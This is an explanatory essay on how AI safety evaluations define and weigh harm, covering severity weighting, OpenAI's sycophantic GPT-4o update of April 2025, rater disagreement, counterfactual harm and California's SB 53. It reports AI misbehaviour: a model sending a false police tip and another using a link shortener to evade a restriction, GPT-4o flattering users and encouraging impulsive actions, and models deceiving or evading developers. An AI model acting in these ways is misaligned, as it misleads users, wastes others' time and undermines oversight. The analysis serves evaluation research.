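A longer list doesn't help when people agree that an event is bad but disagree about how bad. Suppose that in the same number of runs, one model sends a single false police tip and another uses a link shortener 50 times to evade a restriction. The first model is worse if a false tip is more than 50 times as bad as an evasion. More runs would give better estimates of how often each event happens, but they wouldn't settle how bad each one is. Most agent benchmarks count every violation equally, which treats one false tip as no worse than one evasion.

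People sometimes disagree about whether an outcome, such as flattery by a chatbot, is a harm at all. They then count different events as failures, so there is no single failure rate for a test to predict.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please, a fault known as sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

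Before release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding and general usefulness, among other things, and ran separate safety tests for serious harms. The results were good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different users, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured it. The results of those tests were favourable, so the company released the model despite the testers' warning. It later called this the wrong decision.

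The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, a sycophantic model will do well on both that reward and a test of whether users like it. OpenAI had no equivalent of the gridworlds' hidden score to check the model against.

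Not everyone saw GPT-4o's manner as a fault. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained about losing its warmth, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so these users were not defending the worst version. Still, the line between encouragement and flattery depends partly on what people want from a chatbot.

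### From a concept to a score

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a social science framework that separates four levels of measurement. The table applies the framework to flattery and to the forbidden zone in Pong.

| Level | Flattery | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people may mean by the word | Insincere praise, needless agreement, perhaps ordinary politeness | A grave accident |
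| Explicit definition | Endorsing a user's plan that the model would criticise if it came from someone else | The paddle enters the marked zone |
| Instrument | Present each plan twice, once as the user's and once as a stranger's, and have a grader compare the verdicts | A program that reads the paddle's position |
| Score | The share of plans on which the verdict changes | The share of steps with a catastrophe |

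Some people object to the definition of harm, for example because they think people deserve gentler treatment than strangers' plans do. Others object to the instrument used to measure it because they think the grader misreads sarcasm, and a better grader could satisfy them. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a loose concept to an instrument, which makes these objections hard to tell apart and leaves people without technical training little chance to dispute the definition.

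In Pong, the last two steps are close to perfect, since a program that reads the paddle's position will hardly ever miscount. The weak step is letting a paddle in a zone stand for a grave accident, and more precise measurement can't strengthen that step.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that someone built. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. Whoever builds a test still has to decide which outcomes are harmful and how severe each one is.

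A test of a disputed harm can predict behaviour in use quite well once the developer has settled on a definition. OpenAI built a measure of sycophancy after the GPT-4o episode, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results. On a fixed set of prompts, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

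The two results agree closely on the size of the change, though for only one pair of models. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may have learned specifically to avoid what the grader scores as sycophantic. Both results depend on OpenAI's view of what sycophancy is. A user who missed GPT-4o's warmth could accept every figure and still deny that GPT-5 was less harmful.

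### When raters disagree

Many safety tests rely on people's judgements, either directly or as training data for an automated grader. Researchers often collect a few judgements of each item and keep the majority verdict, which discards any disagreement.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) records how raters disagreed about conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 123 US raters each judged the same 350 conversations, giving 43,050 sets of answers. Another part has 990 conversations with about 60 to 70 raters each, from the United States and India. The data include the raters' gender, age group and ethnicity, so researchers can check whether disagreement follows these lines or is just noise.

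Such large panels are useful because small ones can turn a divided opinion into an arbitrary verdict. Suppose 40% of people consider a reply unsafe. A panel of three will call it unsafe 35% of the time, and two separate panels of three will contradict each other 46% of the time. A panel of 123 will call it unsafe only about 1% of the time. Its verdict is much more stable, but 40% of people still disagree with it.

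Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured how much testing a classifier against majority labels, which means counting raters who disagree with the majority as mistaken, can overstate its accuracy. They estimated which of each rater's judgements were stable opinions and which were noise, then compared the classifier with individual raters' stable opinions instead. For a classifier of toxic online comments, this lowered a standard accuracy measure from 0.95 to 0.73. The measure is the chance that the classifier gives a toxic comment a higher score than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

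Disagreement can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two chatbots each write 1,000 replies. Raters who value frankness judge 90% of flattering replies and 20% of harsh ones to be harmful, while raters who value kindness judge 30% of flattering replies and 80% of harsh ones to be harmful.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies | 40 | 10 |
| Harsh replies | 10 | 40 |
| Average number judged harmful by raters who value frankness | 38 | 17 |
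| Average number judged harmful by raters who value kindness | 20 | 35 |
| Average for a panel with half of each | 29 | 26 |

Raters who value frankness count 40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2 = 38 harmful replies from System A. They consider System B less than half as harmful as System A, while raters who value kindness consider it nearly twice as harmful.

If w is the share of the panel that values frankness, System A's count is 20 + 18w and System B's is 35 − 18w. They are equal when w = 15/36, or about 42%. A panel with 40% of these raters would choose System A, and a panel with 50% would choose System B. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not change either panel's choice. If the developer's panel mostly values frankness and its users mostly value kindness, the panel will choose the system that the users consider more harmful.

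One response is to choose the raters openly. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) presented a system that predicts how each rater would judge a comment and lets its user specify the mix of people whose verdict should count. When moderators of online discussions chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed. The system makes the choice of jury visible, but someone still has to decide who should be on it.

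### Defining harm by comparison

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define harm without relying on a vote. Under a common definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this into a formula in *Counterfactual Harm*. For each person, compare the actual outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, such as doing nothing:

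harm = average of max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome)),

where U is a number for how good the outcome is. Because the formula ignores cases where the person ends up better off, benefits to some people can't cancel harm to others.

Their example is a disease that half of patients survive without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% but kills the other 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction. The table shows outcomes for 100 patients, counting survival as 1 and death as 0.

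| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Saved: would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Killed: would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Harm per patient | 0 | 0.1 |

A test that counts deaths gives the treatments the same score, but many doctors would prefer the one that causes no deaths itself. The formula captures this difference. However, it needs a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe for an individual patient.

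A definition of harm also needs a default to compare against, and the choice of default can change whether an action counts as harmful. Suppose a chatbot praises a bad business plan and the user loses their savings. The praise did no harm compared with having no chatbot if the user would have gone ahead without one, but it did great harm compared with the chatbot's previous version if that version would have talked them out of the plan.

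Under the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), an event harms someone only if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. Philosophers have discussed a case where Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so simply comparing the two outcomes implies that Batman harmed him, which seems wrong. Under the paper's definition, if Robin's default is having no clubs, Batman has failed to benefit him but has not harmed him.

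Measuring harm against a default level helps to separate an unhelpful AI system from a harmful one, but people can disagree about the default level too. If users are entitled to honest advice, flattery leaves them below that level. If they are entitled only to entertainment, it may not.

For the false police tip, the natural default is that Claude leaves the form blank. Since the tip never reached an investigator, the murder inquiry presumably went as it would have anyway, so both definitions support Anthropic's view that the impact was minimal. The risk is more worrying under the same definitions. If one such tip in 20 got past the spam filter and wasted ten hours of police time, each tip would waste half an hour on average, and 1,000 tips would waste about 500 hours. Anthropic was judging the tips its models had actually sent, but a forecast for deployment would need to estimate this expected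 harm.

### Legal thresholds

A legislature can settle a disagreement about definitions by setting a numerical threshold. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

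The exact numbers are a political choice. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set its damage threshold at $500 million. An incident that destroyed $700 million of property could have met that threshold but would not meet the one in the law that replaced the bill.

The GPT-4o update would fall far short of SB 53's definition, however much harm it did in total. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If the update had cost each of them $3 through bad advice, the total would have been $1.5 billion, but the losses would have been spread over many separate conversations and mostly would not have been property damage. The law is designed for sudden disasters, so compliance with it is weak evidence about harms that build up in small amounts.

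Under SB 53, whether a model's deception of its developer is a reportable incident also depends on the setting. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers therefore don't have to report deception they deliberately elicit in tests, even if the same act would be reportable elsewhere.

### The case for narrow definitions

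Some researchers respond to these disagreements by testing only for outcomes that almost everyone considers terrible. Even people who disagree about whether flattery is harmful mostly agree that mass death is. If both groups in the invented example also saw System A give usable instructions for a biological weapon and System B refuse, they would probably agree that System A was more dangerous, even if they disagreed about how it should talk to users.

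Narrow definitions also make results easier to check. Two laboratories can run the same test and get comparable scores, and a developer can't quietly relax the definition after seeing an unwelcome result. OpenAI's testers were right that something was off about GPT-4o, but an outsider could not have reproduced their impression or compared it with one of the next model. For research on methods, the definition may not need to match a real harm. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know whether they could make a classifier extremely reliable, and injuries in stories gave them something definite for it to detect.

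People who agree about which outcomes are harmful may still disagree about the behaviour that a test can observe. A model can fail a safety test without anyone dying, so the test's designers must decide which replies make a death more likely. One of Anthropic's examples of harm is a user who asks about the right dose of a drug for a harmless reason, where the answer carries a high risk of unintended harm. A detailed answer might help someone take a medicine safely or lead them to take too much, and a refusal might leave them to guess, so raters who all want to prevent poisoning can disagree about which reply is safest.

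Agreement also weakens quickly outside the extreme cases. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* and found that views on which kinds of content were worse varied significantly between countries. A company that wanted one severity scale for all its users would have to overrule many of them.

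After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour would be grounds for stopping a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. This lets harms without an agreed measure influence the decision. It also loses some of the advantages of a clear test, because the company has to decide each time whose concerns are serious enough to delay a product that users like.
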